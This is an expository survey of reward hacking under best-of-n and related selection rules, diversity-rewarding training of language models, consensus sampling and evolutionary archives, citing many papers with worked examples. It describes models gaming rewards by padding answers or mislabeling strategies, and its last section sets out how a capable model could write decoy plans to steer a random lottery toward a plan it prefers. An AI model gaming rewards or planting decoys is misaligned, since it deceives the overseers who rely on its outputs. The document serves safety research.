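The diversity term improved quality by 0.53 and 0.66 points without lowering the proxy score, which is direct evidence that variety can reduce reward hacking. But the rest of the method accounted for most of the recovery. An ordinary KL penalty gave the best quality but a lower proxy score. He and colleagues did not test the diversity term on the image model without also penalizing departures from the reference model, so the results don't show whether variety would help much by itself.

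## Language models that sample many answers and pick by score

Developers can also choose among a trained model's answers without changing the model. The selection rule they use on a large scale is best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues note that the makers of Llama 2 even trained their model on answers selected with best-of-n.

Picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers is attractive because it greatly raises the score while keeping the KL divergence from the model's ordinary output below log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the chosen answer outscores a fresh draw from the model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 99% for 100 draws. Neither bound depends on the true value of the answers.

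### Why more draws can lower the true value

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, reduce the effect of *n* to a single curve. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true value of the answers at quantile *u* of the proxy score, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The average true value of best-of-n is then

*V*(*n*) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) × *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*.

As *n* grows, the weight *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest-scoring answers. With 64 draws, half of the returned answers come from roughly the top 1% of scores. A scorer can therefore rank ordinary answers well and still fail badly when used to pick the best of many. If its errors lie only in the top 0.1% of scores, they affect about 1% of best-of-10 selections and about 63% of best-of-1,000 selections.

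What happens at the top depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose that true value is bounded and that each score is the true value plus an independent error. Gui and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If errors follow a normal distribution, true value keeps rising towards its maximum. Very large errors are so improbable that a very high score nearly always indicates a good answer.
- If large errors become rarer at a steady exponential rate, true value levels off above the model's ordinary average.
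- If very large errors are fairly common, as in a power law, true value eventually falls back to the ordinary average. An extreme score then reveals almost nothing about the answer.

Best-of-n does not end up worse than a single random draw in any of these cases. It ends up worse only if the scorer's errors favor bad answers. This can happen when the scorer is less consistent on bad answers than on good ones, so that the highest scores mostly go to bad answers it has greatly overrated. In one of the simulations where this made true value fall, the scorer still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

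### How often it happens with real scorers

Huang and colleagues found that as *n* grew, the accuracy of best-of-*n* on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern. Both papers propose more cautious selection rules whose accuracy did not fall as *n* grew.

Gui and colleagues looked for the problem more widely, in 65 combinations of 13 learned scorers and five tasks, with up to 32 answers (*n*) per question. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average. With one scorer, accuracy peaked at *n* = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by *n* = 32. With three others, accuracy fell with every increase in *n*, by a total of 7.6 to 17.1 points. The other four tasks showed no such failure, although accuracy that is still rising at *n* = 32 may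 fall with more answers.

Drawing fewer answers worked about as well as a softened rule that sometimes returns lower-ranked answers. The researchers chose a limit on *n* using half of the questions and tested it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, both methods gained 9.2 points over best-of-32. Both require some questions whose correct answers are known. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also describes a method that beats ordinary best-of-n on datasets with reward hacking while drawing far fewer answers.

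### Softened selection and the hacking threshold

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws *n* answers and returns answer *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, with probability

e^(λ*r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λ*r*ⱼ).

With λ = 0, the program picks one of the *n* answers at random, which amounts to imitating the model. As λ grows, it approaches best-of-n. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, its density ratio never exceeds *n*e^λ/(e^λ + *n* − 1), which is less than e^λ when λ is positive. With λ = 3, the ratio is capped at about 20 however many answers the program draws. This cap disappears if scores have no upper limit, but Khalaf and colleagues avoid that problem in their analysis by converting scores to percentiles.

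Best-of-Poisson runs ordinary best-of-n with a random n, equal to 1 plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The density ratio for the very top answers is μ + 1, which is also the average n, so randomizing n offers no extra protection against a rare exploit. However, when scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score. A developer can therefore closely reproduce the result of training with a KL penalty by adjusting μ, without any training.

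According to the paper's main theorem, as selection gets stronger, true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. The point where a rise turns into a fall is the hacking threshold. The theorem doesn't imply that true value must fall, although it is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

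The theorem is also stated too broadly, because it allows any bounded true value. Suppose the bottom half of answers by score are wrong, the next 40% are right, the next 9% are wrong and the top 1% are right. Best-of-3 is right 63% of the time, best-of-25 only 29%, and best-of-100 63% again, so true value turns twice, first down and then back up. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which *V*(*n*) turns at most as many times as the curve *Q*(*u*) does, so if *Q* has a single peak, *V* has at most one.

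To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values. For best-of-n, it solves

∫₀¹ *r*(*u*) (1 + *n* ln *u*) *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = 0,

where *r*(*u*) is the true value at quantile *u*. The factor in brackets is positive for roughly the top 1/*n* of answers and negative for the rest, so the equation finds the *n* at which a little more weight on the top answers no longer helps. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that proxy score and true value have zero covariance among the answers that the rule returns. If the curve has several turns, a solution may be a low point instead of a peak, so a developer should check the values on either side.

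Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and deliberately built an error into the proxy. It equalled the true value except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true value. When the reversal covered the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n at around 50 draws or more. At 50 draws, best-of-n returns an answer from the reversed 5% about 92% of the time.

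The other experiment used small scorers trained on the preferences of a larger one, whose ratings stood in for true value. The training sets held 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in half the runs the researchers corrupted 25% of the labels. Each scorer rated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true value rose and then fell, tuning either *n* or λ recovered the peak. Where the small scorer disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score. The gains therefore depend on a trustworthy second measure.

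### An error on a rare answer and an error on a common one

Softening the selection limits how far it can move from the model's ordinary output, which helps only if answers that exploit the score are rare in that output. Vansh Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* demonstrates this with five possible answers and two flawed scores, one that overrates the two rarest answers and another that overrates the most common.

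| Answer | Base probability | True value | Score with the error on rare answers | Score with the error on the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single random draw has an average true value of 0.31. When the error is on rare answers, best-of-*n* improves on this at first because answer c comes up more often, and true value reaches 0.68 at *n* = 8. As *n* grows further, answer e comes up more often, and true value falls to 0.29 at *n* = 100 and eventually to 0.10. When the error is on the common answer, best-of-*n* never improves on a single draw. True value falls to 0.18 at *n* = 2 and is almost zero at *n* = 8.

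Answer a makes up half of the base distribution, so a rule that always returns it has a density ratio of only 2 and a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. A rule that always returns answer e has a density ratio of 200 and a divergence of 5.3. A divergence limit of 0.7 would therefore rule out always returning e, the rare exploit, but allow always returning a, the common one. Beirami and colleagues give a similar example with two equally likely answers, in which the divergence of best-of-n never exceeds log 2, although the usual formula grows without bound.

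Wahi also considers a method that can shift the probabilities only by a limited amount and in one fixed pattern, as a rough stand-in for editing a prompt. This method ends at a true value of 0.60 when the error is on rare answers, because it can't make answer e likely enough to do much damage, and at 0.04 when the error is on the common answer. All of Wahi's figures are exact calculations from the numbers in the table, not measurements on language models.

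The next table, which is not in the paper, compares several selection rules on the same five answers, assuming 100 draws. Two of the rules accept any answer that scores at least 0.7, and one of those removes duplicates before picking at random, as the diversity requirement would.

| Rule | Rare error: proxy score | Rare error: true value | Common error: proxy score | Common error: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
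| One random draw (imitation) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Random pick from all that pass | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Random pick from one copy of each that passes | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Random pick from the top five | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Soft best-of-n with λ = 5 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Highest score | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

When the error is on rare answers, accepting a proxy score of 0.83 instead of the maximum of 0.95 raises true value from 0.29 to 0.79. The threshold of 0.7 is favorable here because it happens to exclude the two common poor answers.

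As with the office electricity plans, removing duplicates has opposite effects in the two cases. When the exploit is rare, it raises the chance of returning answer e from 2.5% to 13% and lowers true value from 0.79 to 0.58. When the exploit is common, it lowers the chance of returning answer a from 76% to 50% and roughly doubles true value. The average proxy score hardly changes in either case, so it doesn't show which kind of error is present.

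No published experiment seems to have tested selecting dissimilar answers from a language model's samples and then picking one of them at random, so estimates of how a diversity requirement affects sampled answers still rest on calculation.

### Picking at random from the top few

There is better evidence for the random choice by itself. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) uses mathematics problems with 50 answers each and reports what share of the top-scoring answers were correct, which is also the accuracy of picking one of those top-scoring answers at random. The paper compares a baseline scorer with a stronger one on GSM8K and on a harder set, MATH.

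| Picked from | Cap on density ratio | Baseline, GSM8K | Baseline, MATH | Stronger, GSM8K | Stronger, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 50 | 80.8% | 43.8% | 84.6% | 51.7% |
| Top 5 | 10 | 81.9% | 45.8% | 84.5% | 51.1% |
| Top 10 | 5 | 82.1% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 50.3% |
| Top 25 | 2 | 81.1% | 46.1% | 81.8% | 47.0% |

Picking at random from the top ten answers instead of taking the first reduces the cap from 50 to 5. With the stronger scorer, accuracy falls by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH. With the baseline scorer, it rises by 1.3 and 3.1 points, because that scorer's very top choices are less reliable than the ones just below. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does little harm, however, so these figures don't show how well random choice would protect against a rare but very harmful exploit.

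### Filtering for safety before the pick

Many systems discard answers that a safety model flags and then return the highest-scoring one that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) compares making the final choice at random, by a softened rule, and by maximum score.

In the toy example, 39% of answers are safe, 1% are unsafe but pass the filter, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The unsafe answers that pass have a lower average score than the safe ones, but their scores vary much more. About 2.5% of the answers that pass are unsafe, and picking at random gives an unsafe answer at close to that rate however many answers the program draws. When the program picks the highest-scoring answer instead, the share of unsafe picks rises from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192, and the average true value falls from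 0.79 to 0.20.

The softened rule weights each passing answer linearly by its score above a cut-off, and clips very high scores so that a single extreme score can't dominate. At the rule's standard setting, the unsafe rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. With a much weaker penalty on concentration, the rate rose to as much as 15%.

The results with a language model were less dramatic and depended on the scorer. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 prompts that asked for harmful material, filtered them with one safety model and used another to label the answers as safe or unsafe. With a scorer called Beaver, the maximum-score rule returned unsafe answers 9.1% of the time with one draw and 13.4% with 256. With a scorer called Skywork, the rate fell to 6.8%, below the softened rule's 8.7%. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe answers, so choosing at random gave up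 the safety benefit of maximizing its score as well as the risk.

### Agents that sample whole trajectories

The "answer" in these calculations may be a trajectory, the complete sequence of actions an agent takes. Wachi and colleagues point out that their theory covers this case if a fixed policy generates the trajectories independently and the program scores each as a whole. It does not cover tree search or any other method that uses scores along the way to decide what to try next. They suspect that such methods may amplify a filter's errors more, but they did not test any.

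The density ratio is a reason to share that suspicion, because it compounds when an agent selects at every step, as a quantilizer's does. In a ten-step task, returning the best of four whole trajectories keeps the ratio to at most 4. Taking the best of four options at every step requires generating the same number of steps, but the ratio can reach 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Wahi adds that comparisons between such agents are meaningful only if the environment and available actions stay the same. For example, giving one agent access to a file with the answers would change the task. Neither paper ran an experiment with agents, and there seems to be no published test of a lottery among an agent's whole plans.

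### Returning only what several models agree on

Some selection rules favor answers that agree with each other, unlike a diversity requirement. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* reports that on the MATH problems, taking the most common answer among the stronger scorer's top five was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 51.1% for a random pick from the same five. Such a vote works when a program can easily tell whether two answers are the same.

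Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the idea to answers that never match exactly. They want protection against harms that nobody can detect by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an image. Their method needs *k* models that can report how likely they would be to produce a given answer, and it assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. It uses no proxy score and works in up to *R* rounds:

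1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw an answer *y* from it.
2. Ask every model for the probability it gives to *y*.
3. Accept *y* with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these figures, divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If no answer passes in *R* rounds, return nothing.

If only one of three models would ever produce a particular answer, and *s* is 2, the two smallest probabilities are zero and the method always rejects that answer. The chance of returning an answer *y* in a given round is at most the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models assign to it. That average can't exceed the average probability under any *s* safe models, so over *R* rounds the risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models have no more influence than someone who may choose one of *R* honest draws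 or refuse them all. When *R* = 3, that influence is two bits per answer.

The drawback is that the method sometimes returns no answer. The chance of this depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. Getting this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which allows a risk up to 44 times that of the safe models. Real language models may have far less overlap than 0.2 on long answers, because even two good models rarely give similar probabilities to the same page of text.

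In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and the share of prompts without an answer fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the source hiding the number gave all its probability to a single picture. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of returning such a picture could be as high as 12%.

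Applied to Wahi's five answers, consensus sampling has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a diversity requirement. It protects against a fault in one model but not against a fault that most of the models share. Suppose two models follow the base distribution and a third always returns answer e. Picking a model at random returns e about 34% of the time, while with consensus sampling at *s* = 2, only about 1% of the answers returned are e. But consensus sampling still returns the worthless answer a about half the time, because the other two models both often produce it.

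A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to reduce refusals. In one version of its algorithm, if no answer passes, the program has a 50% chance of returning one of the rejected answers. It shortlists the rejected answers with the most agreement, then picks the one to which the remaining, more favorable models assign the highest probability. If the models' possible answers don't overlap at all, the program can return an answer that only one model would ever give.

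## Language models and program search rewarded for variety

A diversity requirement only works if there are dissimilar answers to choose from, but language models often give much the same answer to repeated requests. Researchers have tried to increase the variety through prompting and training. Once a program optimizes a measure of variety, that measure becomes a second proxy score with its own errors.

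### How alike repeated answers are

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers to a request as different only if someone who has read one would benefit from reading the other. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to make this judgment, and it matched human labels on 79% of test pairs. Out of ten answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 different ones on average and GPT-4o gave 2.9. Larger models tended to give less varied answers than smaller ones. For example, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave 6.7 different answers, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion gave 3.2.

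In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of language models' answers with embeddings, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. They drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and in 79% of cases the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, so drawing candidates from several models may add less variety than a designer would expect.

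Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains. Neither study has a human baseline, but in the NoveltyBench study, eight authors from one institution answered the prompts themselves and gave more varied answers than most of the models.

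Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that models give some answers more often than others. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and of the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. If a program drew five of these answers at random, all five would use the river metaphor about 45% of the time. If it kept drawing until it had five different metaphors and then chose one of the five at random, it would choose a rare metaphor 80% of the time instead of 15%. As with Wahi's five answers, this helps if the most common answer is a bad plan and does harm if the rare answers are bad plans.

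### Asking for a varied list

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the repetition to the people who rate answers when developers train a model on human preferences. Raters seem to like familiar text. The paper models the reward as

reward = true value + α × log(probability under the original model),

and estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the original model, from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. If developers then train on this reward with a KL penalty of strength β, the original model's probabilities rise to the power 1 + α/β before the true value has any effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, the original model gives them 60% and 40%, and the power is 5. After training, the first answer comes up 88% of the time.

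Their remedy is a prompt that asks for, say, five answers together with the probability of each. In creative writing, the answers were on average 1.6 to 2.1 times as dissimilar as with an ordinary prompt. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 with the ordinary prompt and 3.01 with the new one. Simply asking for five jokes reached 2.93, so the stated probabilities added little there. They added more for poems, which were rated 1.90 with the ordinary prompt, 2.39 with the new one and 2.07 when the new one left out the probabilities.

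*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking a model to list all the answers worked about as well as the original verbalized prompt, or better. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 93% of the possibilities when the prompt asked for all of them, and 78% with the original verbalized prompt.

Asking a model for a list can lower quality. Zhang and colleagues found this with the basic version of their prompt, though the drop was smaller in larger models. In the larger models, versions that asked for reasoning first or spread the list over several turns improved quality.

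Rewording the request can raise measured variety without clearly adding ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings varied rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, based on another language model's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers that the labeler could not classify roughly doubled, which makes the count of ideas less reliable but may also mean that more answers were odd.

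One experiment in *Verbalized Sampling* comes close to the last step of the four-step recipe. In it, a model tried to persuade another model, which played human participants, to give money to charity. At each turn, the model being persuaded wrote several possible replies, and the program picked one at random, either with equal chances or weighted by the probabilities the model had stated. The simulated donations matched those of real people better than with ordinary prompting. The experiment had no acceptability threshold and no flawed score that random choice could guard against, so it doesn't show whether the method improves safety.

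The cap of *N*/*k* on any plan's density ratio also no longer holds when the model writes the whole list in one reply, because a reply with five plans is a single draw in which each plan depends on the ones before it. A plan that the model would give once in a million separate answers could appear in every list of five, and a lottery would then select it 20% of the time. The verbalized prompt can ask for answers with a stated probability below 0.10 to elicit rare plans.

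### Training models to vary

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on pairs of answers, chosen by a rule much like the first three steps of the recipe. The program samples a pool of answers and scores them. It takes the answers within a set distance of the highest score, a fraction ρ of the pool's score range, and picks the most unusual of them. It also picks the least unusual answer within the same distance of the lowest score. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. "Unusual" can mean improbable under the model, made of rare words, or rated most different by another language model.

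When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for random characters, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. An average of 24% of its valid outputs were distinct across names, cities and occupations. Ordinary preference training, with the model generating new examples throughout, lowered this to 9%. The new method raised it to 54% at a similar quality score. The next table shows how ρ affected full stories, using 16 stories per title.

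| Training | Distinct words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 766 | 0.161 |
| Ordinary preference training | 708 | 0.164 |
| ρ = 1% | 709 | 0.164 |
| ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

Loosening the threshold increases variety but lowers quality, slightly up to about 30% and clearly more at 50%. The quality score also missed some errors. In a related task that called for exactly five words, the reward model did not penalize answers with the wrong number of words, so the researchers manually scored those answers 0.

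Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present DARLING, a reinforcement learning method, in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. DARLING samples eight answers per prompt and uses a classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other seven that differ from it. They compared this with a cruder version that measures how different an answer is by counting its four-word sequences that appear in none of the others.

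| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate against a reference model | Different answers out of 10 | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Quality only | 52.6% | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| Quality × new word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality × different meaning (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

Training on word sequences made the wording more varied than the original model's, but the number of different answers fell from 5.28 to 3.59. DARLING avoided this loss and had the best win rate. Its result for different answers is not fully independent, however, because the classifiers used in training and testing learned from the same human labels and may share mistakes.

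DARLING's formula allows a rough calculation of what such training does to an exploit. Suppose an exploit has a quality score of 0.9, four different honest answers each score 0.8, and nothing holds the model close to its original behavior. Training raises the share of any answer whose reward is above average, until all the rewards are equal. If the exploit's share is *x*, this happens when

0.9 × (1 − *x*) = 0.8 × (1 − (1 − *x*)/4),

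which gives *x* ≈ 27%. The exploit ends up there whether it began as the model's favorite or as a rarity that training happened to sample. Training on quality alone would end with the exploit nearly every time. But the multiplication sets no upper limit. If the exploit scored ten times as high as the honest answers, its share would settle at about 90%.

### How models satisfied the measure without varying the answer

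In competition mathematics, the measure based on word sequences failed because it encouraged something like the padding produced by classical planners. Li and colleagues found that the model often wrote text in another language or added reflections on how hard the problem had been. In one example, it gave the final answer, 8, and then described which parts were tough and what it had learned. After training with this measure, the model's first answer to a problem was right 22.5% of the time, compared with 23.4% after training on correctness alone and 26.9% with DARLING.

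Multiplying by quality did not prevent this, because a correct answer stays correct when irrelevant text follows it. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) saw the same exploit when they measured quality only by correctness, so they used a reward model that scores the whole response (*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*).

Chen and colleagues also compared two ways to measure the variety of a group. Training on the average distance between pairs produced a model that mostly recommended two cities to travelers. As with sets of plans, a group that contains copies can still have a high average, and here it can even score higher than a group without them. Two copies of one answer and two copies of another that points in the opposite direction have an average cosine distance of 1.33, while four answers at right angles to one another have an average of only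 1. The other measure is the determinant of the table of similarities, which is the squared volume that the answers span. It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and training on it produced the widest range of cities.

A model rewarded for variety can also exploit the reward by writing longer responses. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the model was rewarded for variety in wrong answers or in all answers, its responses became extremely long and its test performance dropped sharply. Rewarding variety only among correct answers stopped this.

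*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method that combines several such defenses. The model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, and each answer is rewarded for its distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold. The threshold is based on five answers from a frozen copy of the original model, so it does not rise if the model learns an exploit during training. The method also penalizes excessive length, a switch of language, and formatting errors such as repeating the role number. On the diversity tasks, it scored 0.48 for semantic variety, compared with 0.27 for Diverse Preference Optimization, and it scored 7 percentage points higher on general ability. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 40 different ones, more than twice as many as before training.

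Users can choose whether to get this variety, since they can ask for a particular role or for none. *PRISM* (2026) has the same aim but uses a different training method. A designer could add the random choice by having an ordinary random number generator pick the role. However, an unusual exploit that passed the quality threshold would still receive extra reward.

Learned classifiers are harder to satisfy with rewording alone, but some of Li and colleagues' examples leave room for doubt. In one, a user asks for a single store that sells leather wallets and says that no reasoning is necessary. Before training, the model answers "Amazon" four times. After training, it recommends Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with a paragraph of reasons. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, although both send the user to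 the same store and the user had said that reasons were unnecessary. In another example, the trained model picks the number 53 in two of its four answers. Three of the four describe a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a model that only writes text almost certainly did not use.

### Archives of dissimilar high scorers

Evolutionary search has rewarded variety for longer. It changes existing solutions at random and keeps the changes that do well. The algorithm MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced, keeps the best solution of each kind instead of only the best overall. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) sets out the procedure:

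1. Choose the features that define a kind, such as a robot's speed and height, and divide their possible values into cells.
2. Score some initial solutions and put each in its cell.
3. Pick a solution from the archive at random and alter it at random.
4. Measure the features and the score of the altered solution.
5. If its cell is empty or holds a lower scorer, put the new solution there.
6. Repeat from step 3.

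The program selects solutions to alter at random, but the user doesn't choose the final solution that way. Someone who wants a record score takes the highest-scoring solution in the archive. If that solution exploits a flaw in the scoring, the legitimate solutions in other cells don't affect the outcome.

How much the archive protects a user who draws a cell at random depends on the features that define the cells. In the boat race, suppose the features are average speed and the side of the course where the boat spends most of its time. A boat can circle fast or slowly on either side, so circling policies can fill every cell and displace all the boats that simply finish. If one feature is whether the boat finishes, some cells are reserved for policies that do. But the archive keeps only the highest scorer in each cell, so a boat that circles for a while and then finishes may still displace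 one that goes straight to the line.

An archive can also help an exploit spread. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argues that the best solutions in different cells probably have much in common, as successful species do, even when they behave differently. If they share a trick that fools the evaluator, altering one of them can carry the trick into new cells. Researchers have also used MAP-Elites to generate images that fool neural networks, a task it suits well because its search for variety helps it collect many different errors.

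AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs an evolutionary search over computer programs, using a language model to propose changes. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), its main purpose is to construct mathematical objects with good numerical properties, and it can also evolve the search methods that look for them. The evaluators that score these objects can miss errors. For example, if an evaluator tests whether a function is positive everywhere by checking a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass, and programs descended from the one that produced it can inherit the dip. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how people review AlphaEvolve's output, verify the numerical evaluations and fill in missing arguments. That review can catch the dip, whereas drawing a program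 from the archive at random would only reduce the chance of choosing one that has it.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a system in which the solutions are coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system selects parents from an archive, lets them produce modified versions of themselves, adds some of these to the archive and discards the rest. The agents cannot change how the system maintains the archive or selects parents, but a flaw in the agents' scores would still favor those that benefit from it.

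Such an archive can also keep an agent with a middling score as a possible parent. This preserves ideas that look unpromising but later turn out well, and it could also preserve the beginnings of an exploit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive whole lineages are. If descendants inherit an exploit, their high scores would count in favor of the ancestor that introduced it.

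### Flaws found by search and decoys written on purpose

In all these cases, optimization finds a flaw and reinforces it. A model that adds remarks after the final answer may have no aim beyond what training rewarded. A capable model that knows a lottery will follow might instead prefer one plan and write the others as decoys. Suppose such a model writes all five plans on the list and prefers plan X.

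| What the model writes | Result of the lottery |
|---|---|
| X and four sound alternatives | X runs 20% of the time |
| Three versions of X that the metric counts as different, and two alternatives | X runs 60% of the time |
| X and four plans that fail the acceptability threshold | X always runs |
| Five different plans that share a hidden step | The hidden step always runs |

If the program weights the lottery by the model's stated probabilities, as in one version of the donation experiment, the model can favor X even more simply, by giving it a high probability. When a person chooses instead, four unattractive alternatives can also steer the choice toward X.

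*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains models to solve optimization problems by varied strategies and gives extra credit for correct solutions whose declared strategy is rare in the group. A model could therefore earn the extra credit by labeling an ordinary method as a rare one. The paper raises this possibility and adds simple rules that compare the label with the content of the response. Such false labels are the closest case to decoys in the work on training for variety, because both misrepresent what a plan is. But the reward for rare labels would be enough to produce them, even in a model with no preference among plans.

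Testing for deliberate decoys would require a different kind of experiment. Researchers could give a model an incentive to favor one plan, ask it for five plans, and compare the other four with the plans it writes without that incentive. If the alternatives got worse only when the model was told that a lottery or a person would choose among the plans, that would be strong evidence of decoys.

A penalty on length or on changing language works against a flaw that arose by accident in training, because developers can see the flaw and retrain the model. It may not work against a model that writes decoys on purpose, because the model could look for decoys that the new penalty doesn't catch.

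Designers can limit the model's opportunities to influence the lottery. If fewer than five plans pass the threshold, the program can stop instead of holding a smaller lottery, so including decoys that fail gives the model no advantage. The program can also request each plan in a separate call that does not mention the others. The model then can't arrange the list as a whole, and the cap on rare plans applies again. But separate calls bring back the repetition that the list was meant to prevent. A program that asked for five metaphors about time this way would often get five that compare it to a river.
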